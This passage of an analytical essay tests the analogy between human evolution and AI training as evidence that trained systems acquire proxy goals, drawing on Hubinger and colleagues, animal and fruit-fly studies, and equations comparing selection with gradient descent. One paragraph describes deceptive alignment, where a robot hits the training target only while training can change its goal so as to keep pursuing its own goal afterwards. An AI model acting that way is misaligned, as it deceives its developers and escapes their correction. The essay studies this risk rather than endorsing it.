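The remaining reason concerns the order in which goals develop. Selection and gradient descent both work by small changes, and each change has to be useful given what is already there. To pursue food, an agent needs to predict which actions lead to food. To pursue descendants by way of food, it must also understand how food leads to descendants. That understanding is no use until the agent can predict how to get food, so the simpler goal should come first. Hubinger and colleagues call this argument informal and conclude only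 that a system might begin with proxy goals and then possibly come closer to the objective.

If early humans could have evolved and acted on a desire for descendants as easily as a desire for sugar, selection would have favored the desire for descendants if the two goals overlapped only roughly. If they overlapped exactly, selection would have favored neither, and humans could easily have ended up with proxy goals anyway. Whether ease of reach is critical therefore depends on how exact the overlap was, which is not obvious from the human record.

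### Whether anything removes it later

A proxy goal that arises early may not last. If reliable contraception had been available for 100,000 years, people who wanted sex but not children would have left few descendants, and a strong desire for children would probably have become more common. The absence of later correction is therefore critical to humans' current goals.

Training allows corrections that human history did not. Developers can look for situations in which a proxy goal and the objective call for different actions, and train on those. Hubinger and colleagues say that for this method, called adversarial training, to work, every goal that training finds more easily than the objective must have some situation where the two conflict and the system does better by following the objective. They measure how easy a goal is to find by its length in bits. An objective n bits long can have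 up to 2ⁿ − 1 shorter rivals, which is about a thousand when n is 10 and about a billion when n is 30. They infer that the task becomes exponentially harder as the objective becomes more complex.

That may be too pessimistic, since a single situation can rule out many rival goals at once. If each new situation ruled out half of those remaining, thirty would be enough to eliminate about a billion. Finding such situations could still be very hard, especially for developers who do not know which goals the network might have.

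A proxy goal could also survive AI training in a way that had no counterpart in human evolution. A system might understand that training will change its goal if it performs badly, and perform well to prevent this. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. In their example, a robot's training objective is to reach corner A of a grid, but its own goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible over five runs. Training can change its goal only during the first two runs. If the robot goes to B in the first run, training replaces its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the other three. Early humans didn't know about natural selection, so they couldn't have acted to stop it from changing their goals. Deceptive alignment might make proxy goals in AI more likely to last, but the human case gives no support for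 expecting it.

The last step of the chain, a change of environment, is not critical to the existence of proxy goals. Without farming, cities or contraception, humans would have much the same desires, though hardly anyone would have reason to call them proxies. The change matters only to the further conclusion that behaviour will come to work against the objective. Even then, the change can be in what people know rather than in their surroundings. The couple who do not know where children come from, for example, will stop having them once they find out.

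### The broad account and the narrow account

The broad account of human proxy goals needs only selection on results, overlapping goals that nothing later separates, and a product that pursues goals.

The narrow account adds three obstacles to evolving a desire for fitness. The human genome is small compared with the brain it helps to build; Yudkowsky and Soares, in a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put it at around 750 megabytes. Genes affect what a person wants only indirectly, through brain development. And early humans had no concept of fitness for a desire to attach to. On this account, overlap allowed proxy goals to survive, but humans have them because selection had no practical way to produce a desire for fitness.

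A difference between evolution and training can matter much more on one account than on the other. A language model can have a concept of its training objective, whereas early humans had no concept of fitness. On the narrow account, this difference is critical. Selection can favour only variants that exist, and without the concept no humans wanted fitness. If early humans had had the concept, some might have wanted fitness for its own sake, left slightly more descendants whenever pursuing status or sugar lowered the others' fitness, and eventually become the majority.

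On the broad account, the concept only adds one more goal to those that overlap, which is a secondary and rather small difference. For example, if ten proxy goals were tied and selection settled on one at random, adding the objective as an eleventh candidate would lower the chance of a proxy goal from certainty to ten in eleven.

The table applies both accounts to the main features of the human case. If a feature is critical on either account and training is known to lack it, the argument fails on that account.

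| Feature of human evolution | In AI training | Broad account | Narrow account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection acts on results, not on goals | shared | critical | critical |
| Several goals give much the same results | shared | critical | critical |
| The product pursues goals | unsettled | critical | critical |
| Nothing corrects the proxy goal in time | unsettled | critical | critical |
| A proxy goal is easier to reach than the objective | unsettled | secondary | critical |
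| A small genome limits what selection can specify | different | secondary | critical |
| Control over the mind is indirect | different | secondary | critical |
| No concept of the objective is available when goals form | different in language models, except perhaps early in training | secondary | critical |
| Nobody chooses what counts as success | different | secondary | secondary |
| Conditions later change a great deal | unsettled | matters only to divergence | matters only to divergence |

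Some of these entries are open to dispute. Goals certainly overlap in small examples such as the maze with red doors, but it is unclear how many still overlap after training on billions of varied examples. The entry about choosing what counts as success reflects a common criticism. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding than natural selection. But a breeder also selects on results and could end up with animals that do the right thing for the wrong reason, so this difference isn't critical on either account.

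The argument passes Bartha's test on the broad account. Training shares at least one critical feature with evolution and is not known to lack any, so it is plausible, in his undemanding sense, that trained AI systems will have proxy goals. The argument fails on the narrow account, because training has no small genome and adjusts the network's parameters directly. The two accounts differ on how humans got proxy goals, so evidence about how evolved drives arise could change the verdict without any new evidence about neural networks.

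The reasons that Hubinger and colleagues give differ in how much they depend on features specific to evolution. Their point about numbers would apply to any process that selects on results, and their point about order to any process that works by small changes. Their point about information depends heavily on the genome, and they say that evolution seems to differ from machine learning here. Their point about the amount of thinking required falls in between. Working out what served fitness was close to impossible for early humans, but working out what serves the training objective might be easy for a capable network.

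Yudkowsky and Soares also draw on both accounts. Their general explanation of the gap between human goals and fitness is broad, but their explanation of friendship is much narrower. Looking like a good friend helped human ancestors survive, but a small genome could not hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so selection produced people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so they do not expect it to produce real friendship.

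Caring about friends for their own sake is a proxy goal. If humans have it because their genome is small, then the genome helped cause at least one of the proxy goals the analogy relies on. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the genome determined which proxy goals humans got, while selection on results ensured that they would get some. That reply is consistent, but they would need a reason to think that a less constrained process will arrive at different proxies rather than at the objective. They say that gradient descent "casts a far, far wider net" than natural selection, but a wider search might also find the objective.

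### Obstacles that would each have been enough

Imagining evolution without a feature can give the wrong answer when two features would each have been enough. A door with two locks stays shut if someone opens only one, even though the locks are what keep it shut. Suppose that a small genome and the lack of a concept of fitness were each enough to prevent a desire for fitness. Taking away either one would leave human proxy goals in place, so neither would count as critical under this test.

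Bartha's definition of a critical feature leaves open how to treat cases where any one of several obstacles would have been enough. A sensible approach is to consider removing all the obstacles together. In the narrow account, the critical feature is then the presence of at least one obstacle that prevented selection from producing a desire for fitness. A small genome, indirect control and the lack of a concept of fitness could each have done this. Training lacks the critical feature only if it has none of these obstacles.

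AI training has no small genome, and gradient descent acts on the network directly. But early in training a network has no concept of anything, including its objective. If it acquires drives at that stage and keeps them, as Yudkowsky and Soares think fairly likely, then one of the obstacles was present when its goals formed, and the argument could survive even on the narrow account. If the network instead understands its objective before it acquires drives, the argument fails on that account, so a critic would do more damage by showing this than by listing differences between genomes and networks.

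### Retreating to a broader chain

An advocate can easily answer almost any difference by removing a detail from the causal chain. When a critic points out that networks have no genome, the advocate says that the genome was only one way of making some goals easier to reach than others. When the critic adds that language models know what their objective is, the advocate says that knowing about a goal is not the same as having it. Eventually the only claim left is that a process which selects on results can produce something that pursues a different result. No discovery about neural networks is likely to reveal a critical difference between evolution and training when the claim is this general.

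An argument from analogy can leave out irrelevant details. The third dimension did not matter to the argument from squares to cubes, but we can check that proof to see which features it uses. An advocate who drops the genome from the explanation of human goals needs similar grounds, such as evidence that proxy goals arise just as readily where the obstacles are absent. Dropping it only because networks lack one would protect the argument from any objection and give us no reason to believe the shorter chain.

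Even when retreating to a broader chain is justified, it lets us predict less. Someone who knew the detailed explanation of the human taste for sugar could have predicted that people would eat too much of it once it became cheap. With only the broad account, they could have predicted only that humans would want some things other than fitness.

Bartha describes a similar difficulty in archaeology. Among the San people of southern Africa, certain images symbolise religious ideas and hallucinations. Archaeologists have used this to interpret similar images in European caves that are more than 20,000 years old. A general principle that humans use certain motifs to symbolise such things would cover both cases. Bartha thinks this principle is too broad, and that it is unclear how to weaken it and still support the inference about the caves.

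To predict a network's goals, an advocate of the analogy would need to know what goals depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strict form of such knowledge, called a determination rule. For example, if a used car's value to a buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, then two cars that match in all of these have the same value to her. Nobody has a rule like this for the goals of trained networks, although the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* hopes for at least a rough one. Even with a rule, we could infer a network's goals from the human case only if evolution and training matched in every respect the rule mentioned.

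The broad account also doesn't predict how far a proxy goal will differ from the objective. It fits a network whose goal departs from the objective in one situation out of a million as well as a network whose goal is entirely different. Human behaviour shows a similar range, from couples who use contraception to have three children instead of eight to people who never want any. Yudkowsky's conclusion that advanced AI will kill everyone requires a large and dangerous gap, so showing a small one is not enough. To argue for a large gap from the human case, an advocate would have to add back some of the details the broad account leaves out, for instance by arguing that crude early drives are hard to dislodge, and then show that AI training shares them.

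## Biological evidence on how evolved proxy goals arise

The argument from human evolution rests on the premise that natural selection favoured one thing and produced minds that want something else. Some critics reject this account of the analogy's source, either because they deny that natural selection has any objective that human goals could differ from, or because they think humans want much the same thing as selection favoured.

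### Whether fitness is an objective

People who argue against calling fitness an objective often start with the peppered moth. Most peppered moths in England were pale until soot from factories blackened the trees and made pale moths easy for birds to see. Dark moths then became common, and when the air grew cleaner, pale moths became common again. Biologists can describe each change as the spread of fitter moths, but the color that made a moth fitter changed from pale to dark and back.

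Suppose 100 moths each carry two copies of a colour gene, which has a pale and a dark variant. Thirty-six moths have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. Birds eat none of the first group, a quarter of the second and half of the third. The pale copies fall from 120 to 108 and the dark ones from 80 to 52, so 90% of the pale copies survive but only 65% of the dark ones. The pale variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. In this example, those survival rates are the variants' fitnesses, and they only summarise what the birds did. Critics conclude that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, and is not a target. They add that engineers can keep a training objective fixed, so AI systems may pursue their objectives more reliably than humans pursue fitness.

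But the changes in colour all happened because moths that birds eat leave no more offspring. Someone who knew this could have predicted that soot would favour dark moths. The same can happen in training. When a program learns the game of Go by playing against copies of itself, a tactic that beats the early copies may lose to later ones. Training first strengthens the tactic and then weakens it, even though the program's score always depends only on winning.

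The argument also works without the word "objective". The human taste for sugar spread because it helped people survive, and it has outlasted that benefit, which can be true even if evolution aims at nothing. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an online dialogue, one of the two debaters ends up close to this position. He gives up the idea that evolution has a utility function (a ranking of outcomes that an agent tries to maximise), because natural selection does not plan ahead, but he still thinks that strong selection for one thing produced creatures that pursue another.

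### Population growth and the wish for children

The other debater, Jacob, thinks humans are a success by evolution's standard. He estimates that humanity has more than 10,000 times as many copies of its genes as a typical great ape species. People shaped the modern world in pursuit of their own goals, and that world contains an enormous number of human genes, so Jacob infers that any gap between human goals and fitness has had little effect so far. His opponent replies that people developed technology for reasons other than spreading their genes, and that population growth was a side effect. He would judge what people want by what they do when they have a choice. Few men are keen to donate sperm, for example, though Jacob points out that some do it unpaid and a few have committed crimes to do it.

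Natural selection changes how common one inherited variant is relative to others, so population growth is a poor measure of what it favoured. If every couple raises four children, the population doubles each generation, but no variant becomes more common relative to the rest. For the same reason, a falling birth rate does not show that humans have diverged from fitness. Better evidence is that some people could easily have left more descendants and knowingly chose not to.

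A more recent objection is that most people do want descendants. In a 2022 poll, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted them. Many people also care whether there will be people like themselves in the future. And a stronger drive to reproduce might have left less time for other activities that helped humans multiply, including farming and industry.

Many people want children, so humans are not indifferent to reproduction. Of all common human goals, wanting children may be the closest to wanting fitness. It is still a proxy goal, because many people who want children stop at two, and adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. Someone who wanted fitness would have little reason to do either. But the gap between a person's goals and fitness is much smaller for a devoted parent of four than for someone who never wants children.

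### Birth rates and diet

Worldwide, women had about five children each in the early 1960s and have a little over two now. In South Korea they have fewer than one. Contraception, which Yudkowsky emphasises, explains part of the decline, but birth rates in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, well before modern contraceptives existed. Some hunter-gatherers have limited their families by killing or neglecting newborns. A desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving descendants, because a baby needs years of care. People have long weighed having children against other things they want.

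Family size also varies with how people live. Foragers, for whom young children are a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, whose children can work. Perhaps humans evolved to adjust family size to such conditions, and small modern families result from that response. Having fewer children could even serve fitness, since a couple with two children who each raise three will have as many grandchildren as a couple with six who each raise one. But in rich countries nearly all children survive, and a third child rarely prevents the first two from having families. If small families are an evolved response, it now seems to reduce many couples' fitness.

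Selection may eventually correct this. In the simple model of inheritance used earlier, suppose a strong desire for children raised the number of surviving offspring by half. The share of people with that desire would grow from one in a thousand to one half in about 17 generations, or roughly 500 years. The pill has been available for only two or three generations. Low birth rates therefore fit the claim that nothing has removed human proxy goals in time, but we can learn little from them about how long those goals would last if conditions stayed as they are.

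Diet gives clearer evidence about what people want, but weaker evidence about fitness. People buy artificial sweeteners because they supply sweetness with few or no calories. Buyers know this, so they must want the sweetness itself. Much of the heart disease and diabetes that comes from eating badly appears after people have had their children, so a diet can shorten someone's life by years without greatly reducing their number of descendants.

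Observations of living people support the claims that humans have proxy goals and that these goals can conflict with fitness. These observations can't show why selection produced those goals, because nobody can check which other desires early humans might have inherited instead. Comparisons of how species learn pose a similar difficulty, because they rest on assumptions about the evolutionary past that researchers often cannot check (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019, *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*).

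### Animals misled by once-reliable cues

Evolved responses can go wrong in other animals too. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), an article from an American public radio station, recounts how the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and shiny like the females. The biologists then set out four bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes two had attracted beetles, and six males mounted bottles in all. None left until the biologists moved it. Another male had stayed on his bottle while ants bit him.

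The experiment was tiny, but because Gwynne and Rentz placed the bottles themselves, it is good evidence that the bottles attracted the beetles. For most of the species' history, a male that approached large, shiny brown objects would usually have found a female.

Mayflies find water partly by the polarised light that its surface reflects. Dry asphalt polarises light in much the same way, so mayflies lay eggs on it, and the eggs dry out. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea but near a town may be a hotel. Biologists call it an "ecological trap" when a changed environment leads animals to prefer a place that is bad for them, because they still rely on a cue that used to be a good guide.

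These cases show that very different animals rely on cues, and that they can keep doing so after a cue stops being useful. An advocate of the analogy therefore has more evidence than the single case of humans. But we can't use the cases to estimate how often evolved responses fail, because researchers rarely write articles about animals that aren't misled.

It is also unclear whether the beetle has a goal. It may just have a fixed response to a brown shine, as the image classifier did to snow. One test is whether an animal will find a new way to get what it seeks when the usual way is blocked. Some animals pass this test. Kawecki notes in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that birds quickly learn to peck at geometric shapes for food, although nothing like this was part of their evolutionary past. Rats will press a lever for saccharin, which tastes sweet but gives them no energy. The rats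 are much closer than the beetles to humans with a sweet tooth, and are better evidence for proxy goals in other species.

### Evolving preferences in the laboratory

Field studies observe animals whose preferences have already evolved. But fruit flies have a generation time of about two weeks, so biologists can select on a preference and watch it evolve.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, let flies lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. They bred some populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple. They moved all the eggs to the same cornmeal, so neither fruit was better for the larvae. In the orange-selected populations, laying on orange led to more descendants only because the experimenters kept those eggs. At the start, flies in every group laid about 58% of their eggs on orange.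 The populations selected for orange evolved a stronger inborn preference for it, which they showed in tests after 23 and 46 generations.

This is unusually direct evidence for part of the causal chain. Selection acted on where the eggs ended up, and the flies evolved a liking for a flavour that was connected to reproduction only by a laboratory rule they could not have known.

Selecting for pineapple had much less effect. After 46 generations, the surviving populations laid 41% to 43% of their eggs on pineapple, compared with about 40% in the control group, where the favoured fruit alternated. A stronger preference did evolve in populations that also had a chance to learn which fruit to avoid. These laid 45% to 52% of their eggs on pineapple even when tested without that chance to learn. Mery and Kawecki suggest that flies tend to lay eggs where others have laid them, which may have hidden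 the preferences of individual flies from selection. Whatever the reason, knowing what the experimenters rewarded was not enough to predict what would evolve.

In *Are Drosophila preferences for yeasts stable or contextual?*, researchers spent six months selecting flies for choosing a yeast strain that the flies had initially avoided. The selected flies became attracted to it, while the control flies' preferences did not change. The flies were nearly identical genetically at the start, so such a quick genetic change is somewhat surprising.

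Whether a fixed preference evolves at all should depend on how reliable the cue is. Suppose that an inborn preference for orange is right in a fraction f of generations, and that a fly's own experience points to the right fruit with probability r. If learning has a cost c, on the same scale, then learning is better when

r − c > f

For example, if r is 0.8 and c is 0.1, learning does better when orange is right in half of all generations, but the inborn preference does better when orange is right in nine out of ten.

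Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, tested this kind of theory by controlling both quantities for 30 generations of flies. Whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two. In another experiment, she varied how reliable smells and colours were. After 40 generations, flies that had evolved where smell was reliable learned better about smells than about colours, and the reverse held where colour was reliable. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, remark that there are few hard facts about how learning evolves.

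The rule that constant conditions favour fixed preferences has exceptions. In some of Mery and Kawecki's populations, the same fruit was the right place to lay eggs in every generation, but the flies first had three hours in which the other fruit contained quinine, a bitter chemical that kills larvae. Flies that remembered the bitterness were more likely to lay their eggs on the right fruit afterwards. By generation 46 these populations had become better at learning, perhaps because their inborn preferences were still far from perfect. An insecticide accident at generation 27 had killed 14 of the 39 populations, so the later results come from fewer populations.

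Even an animal that learns what is good for it can depend on proxy goals. The flies could learn to avoid a fruit only because they already disliked bitterness. From the first generation, they laid less than 2% of their eggs on jelly containing quinine, which is bitter. Selection had fixed that aversion long before the experiment, and learning attached it to a new flavour. Learning made the flies' behaviour more flexible, but it relied on an inherited standard of good and bad, which was a proxy for fitness.

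Learning also has drawbacks. Kawecki reports that flies selected for better learning had shorter lives and, as larvae, competed less well for food. In other experiments, flies selected to survive on poor food or to age more slowly became worse at learning. These results give some support to Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that proxy goals require less thinking. If even simple learning burdens a fly, calculating the effect of each action on its descendants would presumably burden it far more.

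Selection can also change traits other than the one researchers are interested in, sometimes without changing that one at all. Kawecki's better learners had evolved by choosing between fruits, but they were also better at associating a smell with being shaken. He thinks human abilities such as solving differential equations must likewise be by-products of selection for something else. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, selecting flies on a maze-learning task changed how they climbed but not how well they learned. This is an example of selection on results favouring the wrong trait if better climbing raised the flies' scores, but it isn't evidence about proxies if climbing changed by chance.

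### Rival explanations of human goals

The fly experiments show fairly clearly that selection can produce a preference for a cue that reliably accompanies reproduction, provided suitable inherited variation exists. It is less certain that human goals arose in the same way. Choosing where to lay eggs is much simpler than seeking promotion for twenty years, and biologists can't breed humans to test whether desires for status evolved as the flies' preferences did.

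Some of those desires may come more from upbringing than from natural selection. For example, nobody inherits a wish to become a professor, but selection may have given people a general desire for respect, which they learn to earn in the ways their culture teaches. If so, human goals are partly learned, and an argument that treats them all as direct results of natural selection leaves out one of their causes.

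It also remains possible that humans evolved proxy goals because following them takes less mental effort than thinking about the objective itself, an explanation Hubinger and colleagues emphasise. If so, proxy goals were the better design for the conditions in which humans evolved, and how far the analogy carries over depends on whether thinking about the objective is as demanding for an AI.

The animal evidence also does not settle whether the broad or narrow account of proxy goals is right. Flies, beetles and turtles all have small genomes that shape their brains indirectly, and none has a concept of fitness. They therefore share every obstacle that, on the narrow account, caused human proxy goals. Studying many more species would strengthen the case that evolution produces proxy goals, but we still would not know whether proxy goals would arise without those obstacles.

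## Mathematical comparisons of natural selection and gradient descent

The equations that describe natural selection have much the same form as those that describe gradient descent. If that form alone were enough to produce proxy goals, they should arise in AI training as they did in humans, however much genomes and neural networks differ.

### What follows from a shared equation

Hesse called two systems formally analogous if the same equation describes both. In *Maxwell, Helmholtz, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Method of Physical Analogy*, Bokulich notes that the same equations recur in physical systems that otherwise have little in common. James Clerk Maxwell and Hermann von Helmholtz both used similarities between electromagnetism and fluid flow to develop their theories.

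Some formal analogies support firm predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how engineers can predict stresses in a structure from water running through a system of pipes, because the equations for twisting solids match those for an ideal fluid. The inference works because the equations determine the stress. An engineer could not use the water to predict whether a metal structure will rust, since rusting depends on chemistry that the equations leave out.

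Bartha rejects Hesse's demand for observable similarities, but he requires that at least some of the similarities behind an argument in the empirical sciences have known physical significance. He thinks an analogy is promising when a single theory might cover both cases, and matching formulas alone give little reason to expect such a theory. Priestley's argument about electricity meets Bartha's requirement because physicists of Priestley's time thought of gravity and electricity as forces that act at a distance, so one theory might have explained both.

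The history of physics includes apparent counterexamples. The philosopher Mark Steiner cited Erwin Schrödinger, who guessed the form of a relativistic wave equation by what Steiner regards as purely mathematical analogy. Steiner found the success of such guesses puzzling. Bartha replies that we can break the reasoning into steps and find a physical basis for at least one.

That reply is harder to make about a case in Fraser's *The development of renormalization group methods for particle physics* (2018). The physicist Kenneth Wilson had developed a method for describing how iron becomes magnetic at a critical temperature, by repeatedly redescribing the iron at larger scales. In 1974 he and John Kogut applied the method to a model of particles. The correlation between distant atoms in the iron has the same formula as a quantity that roughly gives the probability of a particle travelling between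 two points, once physicists multiply time in the particle model by an imaginary number. One direction in space in the iron therefore corresponds to time in the particle model. The method worked even though causes in one do not correspond to causes in the other.

Fraser (2022), in *Justifying the use of purely formal analogies in physics*, argues that shared mathematics was enough for Wilson and Kogut because their problem was mathematical. They wanted a procedure for constructing a model and could check whether it gave finite answers. Fraser adds that a purely formal analogy cannot establish physical or biological facts about the target. Whether a trained network has a proxy goal is a fact about that network, so even Fraser's defence of formal analogies does not justify inferring proxy goals from matching equations.

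However, selection and training are causally as well as formally similar, since changes in both persist because of their effect on results. This is probably enough for Bartha's requirement, and the equations can then help show exactly what follows from the causal similarity.

### Lande's equation beside gradient descent

The biologist Russell Lande derived the standard equation for how selection changes several traits at once:

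Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of a population's average traits, and Δz̄ is how much they change in one generation. W̄ is mean fitness. The gradient ∇ ln W̄ gives, for each trait, how much the logarithm of mean fitness would rise if the average were slightly larger. The matrix G records how much inherited variation each trait has and how far the traits vary together. In the same notation, the gradient descent step given earlier is

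Δθ = −ε ∇J

The minus sign appears only because training lowers a loss while selection raises fitness. The main difference is that evolution has the matrix G where training has a single number, ε.

Suppose selection favours longer legs in some animal but is indifferent to arm length, so the gradient is 0.2 for legs and 0 for arms. Each trait has an inherited variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5, because some genes lengthen both. Lande's equation gives

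change in legs = 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2
change in arms = 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 = 0.1

If selection favors longer legs and the same genes affect both legs and arms, arms get longer too, although longer arms bring no benefit. If leg length had no inherited variation, neither trait would change, however useful longer legs were. Simple gradient descent does not depend on inherited variation, and changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter.

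The dispute between the broad and narrow accounts is partly about G. On the narrow account, no early human had even a slight inherited tendency to want fitness, so G has no variation in that direction and selection cannot move the population that way. Gradient descent can adjust any parameter that affects the loss, although a small adjustment may still be unable to produce a particular goal. Since Lande's equation holds on either account, its resemblance to gradient descent gives no reason to prefer the broad one.

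Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits both processes into a more general formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance, and the matrix M rescales it. The term b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. For natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, and for simple gradient descent, it is the step size times the identity matrix. Frank points out that natural processes set M in biology, whereas people choose it in machine learning. Strong selection tends to use up the variation it acts on, which slows further change until mutation restores that variation.

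The formula also covers Newton's method for finding the maximum of a function, and Bayesian updating, in which someone revises probabilities using evidence. Frank says the formula is not an empirical hypothesis. It comes from the Price equation, which divides any change in an average into parts. A process can therefore fit the formula without sharing any particular mechanism with evolution. For example, Bayesian updating has the same form as natural selection, but nobody expects a statistician's probabilities to acquire proxy goals as a result.

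### When mutation and selection average out to gradient descent

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) makes a stronger comparison by deriving gradient descent from mutation and selection. Neuroevolution means training a neural network by random changes instead of calculated slopes. The paper's algorithm adds a small random number to each parameter and checks the loss, U. It keeps any change that does not raise the loss. If a change raises the loss by ΔU, the algorithm keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the selection is, and otherwise restores the old network.

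A case with one parameter shows why this leads downhill. Let the loss have slope g, so that increasing the parameter by a small amount s raises the loss by about sg. The algorithm proposes +s and −s equally often. It always accepts −s, and it accepts +s with probability of about 1 − βsg. The average change is

½(−s) + ½s(1 − βsg) = −½βs²g

The average step is downhill and proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent. With s = 0.1, β = 1 and g = 2, the algorithm keeps about 80% of the uphill changes, and the parameter falls by an average of 0.01 per proposal. Whitelam and colleagues obtain the same result for any number of parameters, with random noise around the average. If the algorithm rejects every change that raises the loss, it still goes downhill on average, but the step size no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

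Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on networks learning to reproduce a sine wave. One had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. Averaging each parameter across 100 evolved copies gave almost the same network as gradient descent. In a smaller network with less strict selection, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs still followed it.

The match is exact only as mutations become vanishingly small. With larger mutations the network may still learn, but by a different path, and with very large ones it stops learning in any reasonable time. The algorithm also lacks much of what biologists mean by evolution, because it changes a single network, with no population, mating or competition for food or mates. A further problem for the argument from human evolution is that the match describes the average over many runs, whereas humans evolved only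 once, and a single run can end far from the average.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that the acceptance rule comes from physics, not population genetics. He prefers a 2023 result by Kucharavy and colleagues, who showed that an established genetic model of mutation becomes equivalent to stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random samples of the data) in a certain limit. They also found a parallel in the kind of solution that each process favours. At high mutation rates, populations may evolve towards genotypes that most mutations barely harm, even if other genotypes have higher fitness. Machine-learning researchers study "flat minima", where small changes to a network's parameters hardly affect the loss. To use this parallel to predict whether a network will learn proxy goals or the objective, we would need to know which usually gives flatter solutions.

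Grimmer's own derivation starts from a large population that reproduces asexually. He divides it into lineages and shows that the average genotype of each lineage climbs the slope of log fitness with random drift. The lineage's own variance V takes the place of G. If each mutation has variance μ², the drift between generations g and g+1 must have variance

μ²I − (V_{g+1} − V_g)

where I is the identity matrix. Variation that mutation adds must either widen the lineage being followed or appear as random movement of its average. If V stays constant, all of it becomes random movement. Grimmer concludes that stochastic gradient descent, with noise of this kind added, is a faithful simulation of evolution. His standard is stricter than Frank's. Adam, a popular training algorithm, fits Frank's formula as it is, but Grimmer has to alter its momentum term.

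This is the closest of these comparisons, but two of its assumptions fail for humans. Humans reproduce sexually, which breaks up combinations of genes in every generation. Grimmer also assumes that a genotype's fitness does not depend on how common other genotypes are. That is unrealistic for traits such as the desire for status, since the benefit of competing for status depends on how many other people are competing. The derivation therefore supports the comparison less for some of the human goals that advocates cite than it would for traits in bacteria.

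### A proxy that training cannot separate from the target

We can work out what both processes do with a proxy in a very small case. Suppose a model estimates the calories in a drink from a laboratory measurement, x1, and a sweetness rating, x2. The correct answer is y = x1. In training, sweetness is a perfect proxy, because x2 always equals 3x1. The model's estimate is

w1x1 + w2x2

where w1 and w2 are weights that start at zero. During training the estimate equals (w1 + 3w2)x1, so it is correct whenever

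w1 + 3w2 = 1

The weights (1, 0) use only the measurement, and (0, ⅓) use only sweetness. Both have zero loss, as does every other pair that satisfies the equation.

To see where gradient descent ends up, take the loss to be half the average squared error, and choose units in which the average of x1² is 1. Then

J = ½(w1 + 3w2 − 1)²
∂J/∂w1 = w1 + 3w2 − 1
∂J/∂w2 = 3(w1 + 3w2 − 1)

The slope for w2 is always three times the slope for w1, so w2 grows three times as fast. Substituting w2 = 3w1 into the condition for a correct estimate gives 10w1 = 1, so training ends at w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 0.3. The estimate is then 0.1x1 + 0.3x2. Since x2 = 3x1, sweetness accounts for 90% of it.

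The estimates become wrong only when the correlation breaks. An unsweetened drink with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 gets an estimate of 0.1, but the correct value is 1. An artificially sweetened drink with x1 = 0 and x2 = 3 gets 0.9, but the correct value is 0.

Now let w1 and w2 be inherited traits, and let fitness depend only on the accuracy of the estimate. The same combinations of weights are equally fit, because they all give the same estimates. If G stays fixed and we ignore drift, Lande's equation gives the direction in which the population moves from zero. The table compares several cases, including Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its slopes and so increases both weights equally here.

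| Process | Final weights (w1, w2) | Share of estimate from proxy | Estimate when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.1, 0.3) | 90% | 0.1 |
| Adam | (0.25, 0.25) | 75% | 0.25 |
| Selection, equal variation in both weights | (0.1, 0.3) | 90% | 0.1 |
| Selection, nine times as much variance in w1 | (0.5, 0.17) | 50% | 0.5 |
| Selection, no variation in w1 | (0, 0.33) | 100% | 0 |
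| Selection, no variation in w2 | (1, 0) | 0% | 1 |

The case with no variation in w1 resembles the narrow account of human goals, because selection can act only on the proxy. When both weights vary equally and independently, selection reaches the same endpoint as gradient descent.

The proxy's share is high because of its scale, not because gradient descent generally favours proxies. If the sweetness rating used larger units, so that x2 was one third of x1, training would end at (0.9, 0.3) and the proxy would supply only 10% of the estimate. The starting point also matters, because a model that began at (1, 0) would stay there.

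Another difference is that random mutations can keep moving the weights among pairs that do equally well, whereas simple gradient descent stops once the loss is zero. Under the algorithm of Whitelam and colleagues, the average over many runs would settle at (0.1, 0.3), but individual runs would drift away from it. If each mutation had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the algorithm accepted nearly all of them, then after 10,000 mutations w1 would typically differ from its average by nearly 1. Grimmer gives a similar example of a maze whose corridors all have equal fitness. Mutation spreads a population along the corridors until some of its members find the exit, even though there is no fitness gradient to follow.

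Training data that break the correlation remove the tie. Adding the unsweetened drink, whose correct answer is 1, requires w1 = 1. The original drinks still require w1 + 3w2 = 1, so w2 must be 0. The weights (1, 0) are then the only optimum for both gradient descent and selection.

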